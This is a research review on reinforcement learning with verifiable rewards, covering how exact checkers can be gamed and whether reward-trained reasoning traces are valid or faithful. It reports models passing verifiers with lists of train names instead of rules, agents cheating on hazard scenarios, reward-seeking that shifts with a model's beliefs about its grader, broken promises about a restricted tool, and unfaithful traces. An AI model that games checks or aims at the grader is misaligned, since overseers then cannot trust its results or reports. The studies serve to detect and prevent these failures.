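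Pang and Wang explain this with a result about credit assignment. When rollout groups are large, the average GRPO update credits each token according to how much it changes the model's chance of eventually succeeding. A step that rules out many wrong inputs at once raises that chance more than a guess at one input. An outcome reward can therefore favor a better method without checking any steps, if that method succeeds more often on the training problems. The end-supported beams don't meet this condition because the template and the moment equation succeed equally often on them.

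Before the first model had written any reasoning, the researchers could predict from its internal activity, better than chance, which method it would use. For the second model, they could do this only after it had analyzed the function. This suggests that the first model often started with a method already chosen, regardless of what the problem required.

The second model used the general method almost every time on the new functions but still got nearly four in five wrong, so it could evidently choose the method without carrying it out correctly. On one problem, a model trained mostly on single-solution problems worked out the first few positions, wrote that it would solve the others "similarly", and then gave two wrong answers.

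Other studies test whether models can combine skills they learned separately. Adding up the effects of several loads is such a task, and the beam model improved at it. Moving a support is different because it changes the calculation for each load.

Results conflict on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. On *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, it often raised models' accuracy above 69% on individual skills, but the models rarely solved problems that required two of those skills together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned single functions, such as f and g, but not their combinations. Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn to compute f(g(x)) and to use the same skill in new settings.

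*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on what the model already knows. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations, each using the previous result, substantially improved models that had earlier seen worked examples of two-part chains. It didn't improve models that had learned only the separate calculations. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' models could already combine functions correctly some of the time, so there were correct attempts to reinforce.

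Results are more consistently positive when the training problems themselves require combination. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first was needed for the second. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three, which they had never seen, than models trained on the original problems. Accuracy was 69.4% versus 40.3% with 4 billion parameters, and 78.4% versus 58.5% with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

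Transfer can also be uneven within a single task. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies the number puzzle Countdown, representing each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and trees of shapes they hadn't seen. They remained weak on right-leaning trees, where the second half of each calculation contains most of the remaining work, even when they did better on other trees of the same depth. The beam model's mixed results are therefore not unusual, since a model can learn something that transfers widely and still have specific gaps.

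In other cases, models learned a method they had seemed to lack. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on families of programming problems that it had failed even with many attempts. After a long period of almost no reward, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model, trained on final answers, could also use its method on harder systems of equations than it had practiced on.

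*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) generated questions from simulations of many kinds of physical systems. Models trained on these questions, and on no real exam questions, improved on real physics problems, including some from the International Physics Olympiad. The study differs from the beam experiment in too many ways for a direct comparison, but it shows that what a model learns about mechanics from rewards can transfer to other problems.

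Training reward is a poor indicator of whether a model has learned the rule or a template. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared several ways of choosing training problems and found that final training reward barely correlated with later test accuracy (−0.18 across runs). The selection with the lowest training reward, 0.265, gave the best result on GSM8K's school word problems. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the reward rose from 0.80 to 0.93 while accuracy on taller frames barely changed.

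### An experiment that would decide it

A first check needs no new training, because Hage and Buehler have published their model and data. One of their test beams, of length L, has supports at 0.1L and L and a load of 13P midway between them, so each support carries 6.5P. The template gives 7.15P at the roller and 5.85P at the pin. If the trained model often gives those two values as its final answer, it is using the template. If its wrong answers are scattered or incoherent, the errors have another cause. The same test on a few hundred beams would show how common each kind of error is, and whether the trained model uses the template more often than the base model did.

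Finding the cause would take four training runs that differ in only two respects.

| | Reward for the forces only | Reward also requires a correct moment equation |
|---|---|---|
| Supports always at the ends | The beam study's design | Tests the effect of checking the method |
| Supports in varied positions | Tests the effect of wider data | Tests both together |

All four would need the same base model, the same number of questions and a learning rate low enough to avoid collapse. Each would also need several random seeds, with checkpoints chosen on separate problems. The final test should use support positions that no training beam had, exclude symmetrical beams that the template can solve, and have answers that don't depend on rounding. With 1,000 test beams, the standard error at 20% accuracy would be about 1.3 percentage points instead of 8.

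If the model trained on varied supports with a reward for forces alone solved the new beams, narrow data would be the main cause of the failure in the original study. If that model failed but the model with the same data and a checked moment equation succeeded, the cause would be rewarding only the answer. If checking the equation were enough even when the training beams always had supports at the ends, a richer reward could make up for narrow data. Pang and Wang's results suggest the first outcome is the most likely, but none of the studies above includes this comparison for a physical law.

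## How can an output pass an exact check without the task being done?

Late in training, Hage and Buehler's beam model wrote some incoherent text that still earned part of the reward because it had the required layout. A layout checker would be right to accept such text, but the text is useless to an engineer. "Exact" describes how a program applies its test. An exact check can still misread the answer, test too few cases, or accept answers the developers didn't want.

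### Three ways a check can fail

Suppose a developer asks a model for a formula that gives the support forces of any beam on two supports, and a program checks the response.

The program might misread or misjudge the answer. For example, if the correct answer is 6.5P and the program searches the whole response for it, the program will misread a response that mentions 6.5P along the way but concludes with 7.15P, and accept it.

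The test might be incomplete, meaning that the program correctly judges every case it tries but tries too few. If it tries the formula only on beams with a support at each end, the template P · x / L passes every time.

The test might also cover every case but check for the wrong thing. Suppose a developer wants a formula, and the program checks the forces for all 189 of Hage and Buehler's training beams. If the model submits a table of the 189 correct answers, it will pass, even under a more precise comparison, without having produced a formula.

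Whether a failure counts as an incomplete test or a wrong target depends partly on how it is described, since testing a beam outside the list would expose the table. But the remedies differ. A developer can fix a reading error by changing the code, and an incomplete test by adding cases. To fix a wrong target, the developer first has to work out what distinguishes the output they wanted from the one that passed.

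### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a wrong target of this kind using 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars, and states whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

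The usual checker runs the answer as a small logic program and checks that it labels every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. It doesn't compare the answer with a stored rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways. But an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, even though it contains no rule and can't be used to predict the direction of a new train.

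Helff and colleagues added a second check to detect these lists:

1. Give every train and car a new name, so that train0 becomes t1, but leave colors and other attributes alone.
2. Run the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle.
3. Count the answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

A rule about red cars still works after the trains are renamed, but a statement about train0 doesn't, because no train has that name any more. This check needs only the final answer, so it can be used even on models whose developers hide the reasoning.

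The table shows results for seven of the models and settings they tested, with one answer per puzzle. GPT-5 mini ran at three effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering.

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles: real rule found | Hardest 250 puzzles: shortcuts | All 1,000 puzzles: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
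| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest puzzles, the label check alone would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77%, although the model found a real rule for only 3% of them. Eight models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts.

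They conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Their comparison only weakly supports this. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of the shortcuts. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, produced none. The contrast between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 is more informative, because the two had the same training setup except that Olmo 3.1's RLVR stage was longer.

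Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, rewarding one for passing the label check and the other for passing the renaming check. For the copy rewarded on labels, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the label score kept rising while the renaming score leveled off, and the final gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. For the copy rewarded on renaming, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment had one run per reward and used one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the reward.

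Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models deliberately fall back on listing when they can't find a rule, while smaller models have a weaker grasp of the task. Shortcuts are concentrated on hard puzzles, which fits the idea of a fallback. But the researchers couldn't see the OpenAI models' reasoning, so they can only guess whether it was deliberate. They also found answers that looked like rules but named individual cars in their conditions, and they suspect that training favors hiding the shortcut. The label check alone can't explain this, because it rewards open and disguised lists equally.

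The renaming check would also pass a rule that described each eastbound train by its complete set of cars. Such a rule would contain no names, but it would be little better than a list. To catch it, a checker would need to test the rule on new trains or limit the rule's length.

### Right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. Label lists are false positives. False negatives usually come from reading errors, like those in the audit of mathematics checkers that Gupta and Joshi cite.

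A false negative wastes a correct attempt and pushes the policy away from whatever format the checker can't parse. If another format passes, the policy can switch to it, and its measured accuracy will rise even if its mathematics hasn't improved. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* (2026), a small study of one training run on school word problems, found that the same run could look like a success or a failure depending on choices such as how the checker extracts the answer. A false positive is more dangerous because it rewards a wrong output and so makes it more likely.

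Developers can look for a checker's false positives before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many awkward inputs to find its faults. Ray wrote checkers with typical bugs, and a stricter version of each, for mathematics, structured commands to software tools, and code. The buggy checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong responses respectively, and the strict ones accepted none. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false positives from 100 to 28 of 120 wrong responses, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest.

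Ray planted these bugs, so the rates don't show how common such bugs are in practice. A second test used existing software on 60 wrong and 40 right responses. The open-source checker math-verify accepted all the right responses and ten wrong ones. In all ten, the correct value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the task requires a marked answer. A checker built on SymPy accepted all the right responses and none of the wrong ones.

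Ray presents this as a trade-off because the SymPy checker couldn't parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with ten for math-verify. The extra strictness didn't cause the checker to miss any right answers in this set, but it might in one with more varied formats.

Ray also tested whether a reward would lead an optimizer to the bugs. The optimizer was a simple search, with no language model, that repeatedly kept the response templates that scored well and altered them. With the buggy mathematics checker as the reward, the search ended with an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its responses passed the strict checker. With the strict checker as the reward, both figures were 76%.

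### What leaky tests do to a model in training

Incomplete tests are a particular problem for code, because a few test cases can't cover every input. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then measured how such tests affect a model during training, having preregistered the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data.

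Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and five used a newer set of about 105 per task instead. All ten runs lasted 400 steps and used the same tasks and settings. Zhang then scored the final models on other tasks, using the larger kind of test set.

The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but models trained on the larger test sets scored only 0.2 points higher on new tasks than models trained on the original tests. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points. Both groups improved on the starting model.

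The larger test sets have some faults of their own, but these explain only part of the inflated reward. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%. So the training did reward real bugs, though this did little measurable harm.

One reason may be that the model didn't learn to exploit the tests. The share of accepted errors was at its long-run level within the first few steps and didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model also wrote the same wrong outputs. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difficulty in telling exploits from accidents. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that thin tests had missed, and EleutherAI couldn't produce a high rate of hacking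 in any training run within its budget.

Helff and colleagues' training run went differently, probably in part because the errors were different in kind. Listing labels works on every train puzzle, so each success reinforces the same habit, whereas a buggy program that passes the tests for one task doesn't help with the next. Zhang's models were also smaller, and the results don't rule out exploitation in larger models or much longer runs.

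Zhang could predict fairly well which tasks would produce false positives. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the starting model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a correlation of 0.80 with the rewards later given for false positives. A developer could use the same check to decide which tasks need better tests.

### Random errors and systematic ones

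How much error training can tolerate depends on the kind of error. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which RLVR lost little when up to 15% of verdicts were wrong at random, with new random errors each time. Some arithmetic shows why. If a verdict flips with probability e, a right output earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e. The difference between them is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

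If a checker misjudges 15% of outputs, whether right or wrong, the average difference in reward between right and wrong outputs is 0.7 times what a perfect checker would give. The reward is also noisier, but on average it favors right outputs as long as the error rate is below 50%.

Systematic errors don't average out. If a checker always accepts a particular wrong program, that program gets a reward of 1 every time, just like a correct one. The overall error rate can still be small. If the model writes that program in 5% of its attempts and the checker makes no other mistakes, only 5% of the verdicts are wrong. But a policy that always wrote the program would get full reward and never be right. In controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Zhang also summarizes, the effects of systematic false positives ranged from performance leveling off at a low point to complete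 collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

Systematic errors don't always do much harm, as Zhang's own results show. Rahman and colleagues' wrong labels were also systematic, since each affected problem always rewarded the same wrong answer. A moderate share of these labels usually made little difference. An error is probably most harmful when the policy can use one method to earn rewards from it across many problems. A single figure for the tolerable error rate would therefore be misleading.

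### What the training record can't reveal

A developer might hope to notice a growing problem in the training logs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the logs alone can't guarantee this. They assume a binary reward from a verifier that accepts every right output but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, then

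share of outputs that are right = p · (1 − q).

Training raises p, but q can move either way. Suppose p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up by ten points, but the share of right outputs has fallen from 40% to 36%. In general, reward rises while correctness falls whenever

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

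Filtering, as Dymetman describes it, would leave q unchanged on any one problem. But in a neural network, an update for one output also changes the probability of others, and Moya and colleagues identify two effects that can make q grow. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so a larger share tends to grow faster. Second, a change that makes right outputs more likely relative to rejected ones can increase the probability of hacks even more. For example, learning to write valid logic statements would help a model state rules, but it might help it list trains even more. The second effect can also favor right outputs over hacks, and if it does so strongly enough, q falls.

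Their argument about the logs compares a case where every accepted output is right with one where the verifier accepts exactly the same outputs but some are wrong. Training is identical in both cases, with the same prompts, outputs, verdicts and updates. An alarm based only on the logs would go off equally often in both, so its detection rate can't be higher than its false-alarm rate. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the logs can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking right outputs.

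The proof covers monitors whose only information about the task is the verdicts. A person who knows what a rule is can see that a list of trains isn't one. Moya and colleagues add this kind of information by auditing some of the accepted outputs for correctness and using the results to adjust each training update. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward initially rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the fall. The renaming check does something similar automatically for one type of error.

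### Do models come to aim at the grader?

Current agents cheat at very different rates. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

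A model can cheat without thinking about its reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this kind of reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would be rewarded and acts accordingly. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering its boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a coding model might avoid cheating only because it expects the grader to catch it. It then behaves exactly as the developers intended, but might behave differently if it thought nobody was checking.

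The two kinds of model can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They choose two ways of doing the same thing. In Python, for instance, a programmer can often build a list with either a one-line "comprehension" or a loop.
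2. They train one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and papers, which state that graders reward comprehensions while another authority, such as the developer, prefers loops.
3. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare how often each writes comprehensions.

If the copy that was taught that graders like comprehensions uses them in 80% of its programs and the other copy uses them in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer's preference instead would have a negative gap. The developer's opposing preference is necessary because a model taught only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too, or might write more comprehensions just because its training text mentioned them so often.

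Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late snapshots, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed fairly flat and close to zero. The late snapshot's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

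The researchers tested the method on models with known tendencies. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had a grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three versions, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version favored.

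The results don't show why a model sides with the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) notes that the model could value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to some other goal. The results also don't show that RLVR generally has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the finding on published Olmo 3 snapshots from before and after RLVR and found no such effect.

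The negative result covers one family of models, and the o3 run may have differed in important ways, such as the amount of training or the kinds of tasks. Longer RLVR did change Olmo in other respects. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) cites work in which the additional training that produced Olmo 3.1 roughly doubled how often the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Helff and colleagues found label lists in Olmo 3.1 but not in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Neither change requires a model to aim at the grader. A model can notice a test without trying to please the grader, and it can learn to list trains just because lists earned rewards.

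## Does the written reasoning become sound when only the answer is rewarded?

People can mean three things when they call a model's written reasoning sound. The first is validity. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls a reasoning trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and agree with one another and with the conclusion. The second is dependence, meaning the model's answer would change if the trace were different or cut short. The third is sufficiency, meaning a reader could get to the answer from the trace alone.

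A trace can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model recalls the support forces for a familiar beam and then writes out the equilibrium equations. The trace is valid and sufficient, but the answer doesn't depend on it. If the model works from a false formula and gets the right forces by luck, the answer depends on the trace and a reader could follow it, but the trace isn't valid. If the model writes in private abbreviations, the answer might depend on the trace even though nobody else could follow it.

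### Why rewarding answers can favor valid steps

Valid reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this observation into a theorem about GRPO. For one problem, let v be the share of the model's traces that are valid. Let s_valid and s_invalid be the chances that a valid trace and an invalid trace end in the right answer. If the group of rollouts is large, the average advantages are

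valid traces: (1 − v) · (s_valid − s_invalid) / σ

invalid traces: −v · (s_valid − s_invalid) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as s_valid is larger than s_invalid, the average update makes valid traces more likely and invalid ones less likely, even though the verifier never looks at them.

Rewarding only the answer can favor valid traces even when they are uncommon. Suppose 20% of traces are valid, and valid traces reach the right answer 90% of the time while invalid ones do so 30% of the time. Then 18% of all outputs have a right answer and a valid trace, and 24% have a right answer and an invalid one. Most of the rewards go to invalid traces, but valid traces still get an average advantage of +0.97, compared with −0.24 for invalid ones.

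Wen and colleagues assume that s_valid is larger. They call this assumption the Logic Prior because they think models acquire it in their earlier training. It fails when a flaw doesn't affect the answer, as when an upward force is described as "downward". On average, the reward then pushes the model toward neither sound nor flawed reasoning.

The assumption can also be reversed, with flawed reasoning reaching the right answer more often than sound reasoning. Suppose every training beam has supports at 0.1L and 0.9L and a load in the middle, where the template P · x / L happens to give the right force. If the model makes an arithmetic slip in one of every ten attempts with the proper moment equation, the template succeeds more often, and training favors it. Wen and colleagues accept that training could reinforce the base model's mistaken beliefs in this way. They suspect that this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's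 traces were hard to read and mixed several languages.

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem's guarantee is limited because v is the share of all outputs that have valid traces, not the share of right answers that do. In the example above, filtering out every wrong answer, as in Dymetman's analysis, would raise v from 20% to 43%. The other 57% of outputs would still have invalid traces, and GRPO would have no signal left to correct them.

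Wen and colleagues argue that as the model trains on many problems, valid reasoning should succeed more often and lucky errors less often, which would widen the gap between their success rates. This is plausible if sound methods carry over from one problem to the next and lucky errors don't. On a single problem, though, filtering narrows the gap, because the only invalid traces it keeps are those that reach the right answer.

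### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

To test this, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge also finds the reasoning correct. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.) The judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, checked each trace three times.

They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. On pass@k, the base model caught up when both models had many attempts, as in the dispute over whether RLVR extends a model's abilities. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which was released after the base model's training cutoff.

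On a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which the problem doesn't say, and still reached the correct answer, 480. Pass@k counts this solution as a success, but the stricter CoT-Pass@K doesn't.

The trained model's advantage was smaller on MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC, which the base model could already solve soundly with enough attempts. It did no better than the base model on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. In another comparison, RLVR on mathematics didn't clearly raise CoT-Pass@K with many attempts for a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

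Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and tracked individual problems. The share of right answers whose traces passed the judge rose during training. Merely selecting right answers to each problem separately would have left that share unchanged, so the rise is some evidence that sound reasoning on one problem helped with others. After 400 steps, the model got almost every answer right on the problems it had fully learned, but on the median such problem the judge still found flawed reasoning in about 30% of those answers.

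### What a judge can miss

These results depend on how reliably the judge detects flawed reasoning. If it misses a flaw 30% of the time at random, three checks reduce the chance of missing it every time to 2.7%. But if the mathematics is beyond the judge's ability, it will probably miss the flaw in all three checks. Wen and colleagues manually reviewed cases the judge had rejected and agreed with it, but this doesn't show how many flawed traces it accepted.

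In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge whether each of 237 solutions to hard physics questions contained an error. The researchers had already located the first false step in each flawed solution. The models' average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of error-free ones passed) was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The weakest judges did little better than guessing, and the best, Claude Fable 5, reached 84%.

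When the researchers gave the judges the correct final answer, the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but no more, and perhaps slightly fewer, of those with right answers. In another test, the researchers told seven of the judges that the wrong answers in some solutions were known to be correct. Those judges flagged 39 points fewer of these solutions than when they had no answer to compare with. A judge that appears to be checking an argument may therefore be relying heavily on the conclusion.

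Wen and colleagues didn't give their judge the answers, but it could have worked out or remembered some of them. It may then have been lenient towards flawed traces with right answers, which CoT-Pass@K is meant to exclude. Such leniency wouldn't necessarily favor the trained model, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to write traces in which this particular judge couldn't find an error.

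One piece of their evidence depends less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate traces from different stages of RLVR, and later traces produced better models. The copy trained on the final traces was about as accurate on the first attempt as the RLVR-trained model itself. However, even traces that the judge considered flawed became more useful as RLVR went on, and a trace can be useful for training without being valid.

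In an extreme example from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with worked traces, then used a program to check every step of the models' own traces. One model, trained on traces whose words had been lightly scrambled, answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, though none of its own traces passed the check. A model trained on clean traces answered 58.0% of them correctly.

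### Does the answer depend on the trace?

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, examines dependence and sufficiency instead of validity. Its measure of dependence, Causal Importance of Reasoning, comes from cutting the trace short:

1. The model writes a trace of T tokens and an answer.
2. The researchers keep only the first k tokens and make the model answer immediately. They record p_k, the probability it now gives to its original answer.
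3. They compare p_k with p_T, the probability after the full trace, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.
4. They average the result over every cutting point k from 1 to T.

If a model gives the answer 1.65P a 95% probability from the first word of the trace to the last, the dependence score is zero. The answer was fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. The score is higher if the answer becomes likely only near the end.

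For the other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, the researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask a second model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. This test is permissive because the second model can fill in steps that the trace leaves out, and because two matching answers score 1 even if they are wrong.

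Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each of 40 tasks, such as puzzles, geometry and operations on grids of numbers. Accuracy generally improved, but the dependence score fell on 19 tasks and the sufficiency score on 17. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks with low scores before training also tended to have low scores after it.

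The printed traces illustrate the low scores. When asked to rearrange a grid of numbers, the trained model restated the operations without carrying them out. In a run with another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the trace for a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

One explanation is that many of these tasks don't need written reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained another copy of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this copy was about five points more accurate on average than the one that wrote traces. On the other tasks, the one that wrote traces was ahead by about 18 points. So the reward seems to have preserved useful reasoning only where the model needed it.

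That makes the 40-task result less alarming. When the researchers trained the same way on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, where written work is more useful, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, the dependence score from 0.23 to 0.51, and the sufficiency score from 0.23 to 0.42. The main experiments also used a small model with no earlier training in writing long traces and limited each trace to 1,024 tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally improved, but dependence still ended near zero on some tasks.

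But higher scores don't show that the written reasoning is valid. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After training, the model's trace described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Two of those corners lie outside the region. The triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area also happens to be 4.5. A reader could follow this trace to the right answer, and an exact checker would give it a reward of 1.

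Larger models can also reach answers that their visible work doesn't support. In a counting test from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a leading model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Of 80 correct answers on lists longer than models could reliably count, 30 had no actual counting in the trace.

### Teaching a model to use its trace

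Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, they first trained the model to imitate a few traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without showing it the answers. They then ran RLVR as before, with these approximate results:

| Example traces | Dependence at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
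| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% in the runs with more examples. The same reward therefore led to very different traces depending on how the model wrote when RLVR began.

This may help explain why Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found more improvement. They started from two small models that had already learned to write long traces. Their main test planted hints in questions and measured how well another model, reading the trace, could detect a hint's influence. RLVR usually made that influence easier to detect during the first 300 steps, then progress slowed or reversed. The gains were largest when the training data included instruction-following tasks. They came mostly from less varied responses and closer attention to the question, not from greater dependence on the trace.

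The other remedy was to add one of the scores to the reward. A model then earned up to one point for the right answer and up to one more for sufficiency or dependence. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. Models might raise sufficiency just by repeating the question, so the researchers removed such repetitions and still found an improvement.

But some of the resulting traces were nonsense. For a puzzle about how many swaps it takes to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, the model rewarded for making its answer depend on its written reasoning wrote two lists of apparently arbitrary numbers and concluded that the answer was 557. The model may have based its answer on those numbers, which is all the reward required.

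*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that, in another setting, rewarding a model's dependence on its written reasoning brought no measurable improvement. It suggests that a model can earn such a reward by learning to rely on the presence of reasoning text, whatever the text says. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards, so small differences between single runs may be due to chance.

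Reinforcement learning can also make answers depend less on the written reasoning in larger models. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models by starting their traces with a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer. It counted an output as faithful if the argument affected the later reasoning or the answer and the model explained any change of position. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because of contradictions or unexplained changes. Within some model families, adding reinforcement learning after training on examples lowered faithfulness but not accuracy. The test is harsh, since a model that ignores the bad argument and answers correctly also fails.

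### Right answers with flawed steps

The most direct evidence on whether the reasoning is valid comes from people reading solutions that earned a reward of 1. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding only its final answers. Four annotators then examined solutions with right answers but unsound reasoning and sorted the flaws into six kinds.

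| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped condition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Canceling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralizing | Checking three cases and declaring a rule | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Jumping to the right result after confused work | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Treating a triangle as equilateral | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

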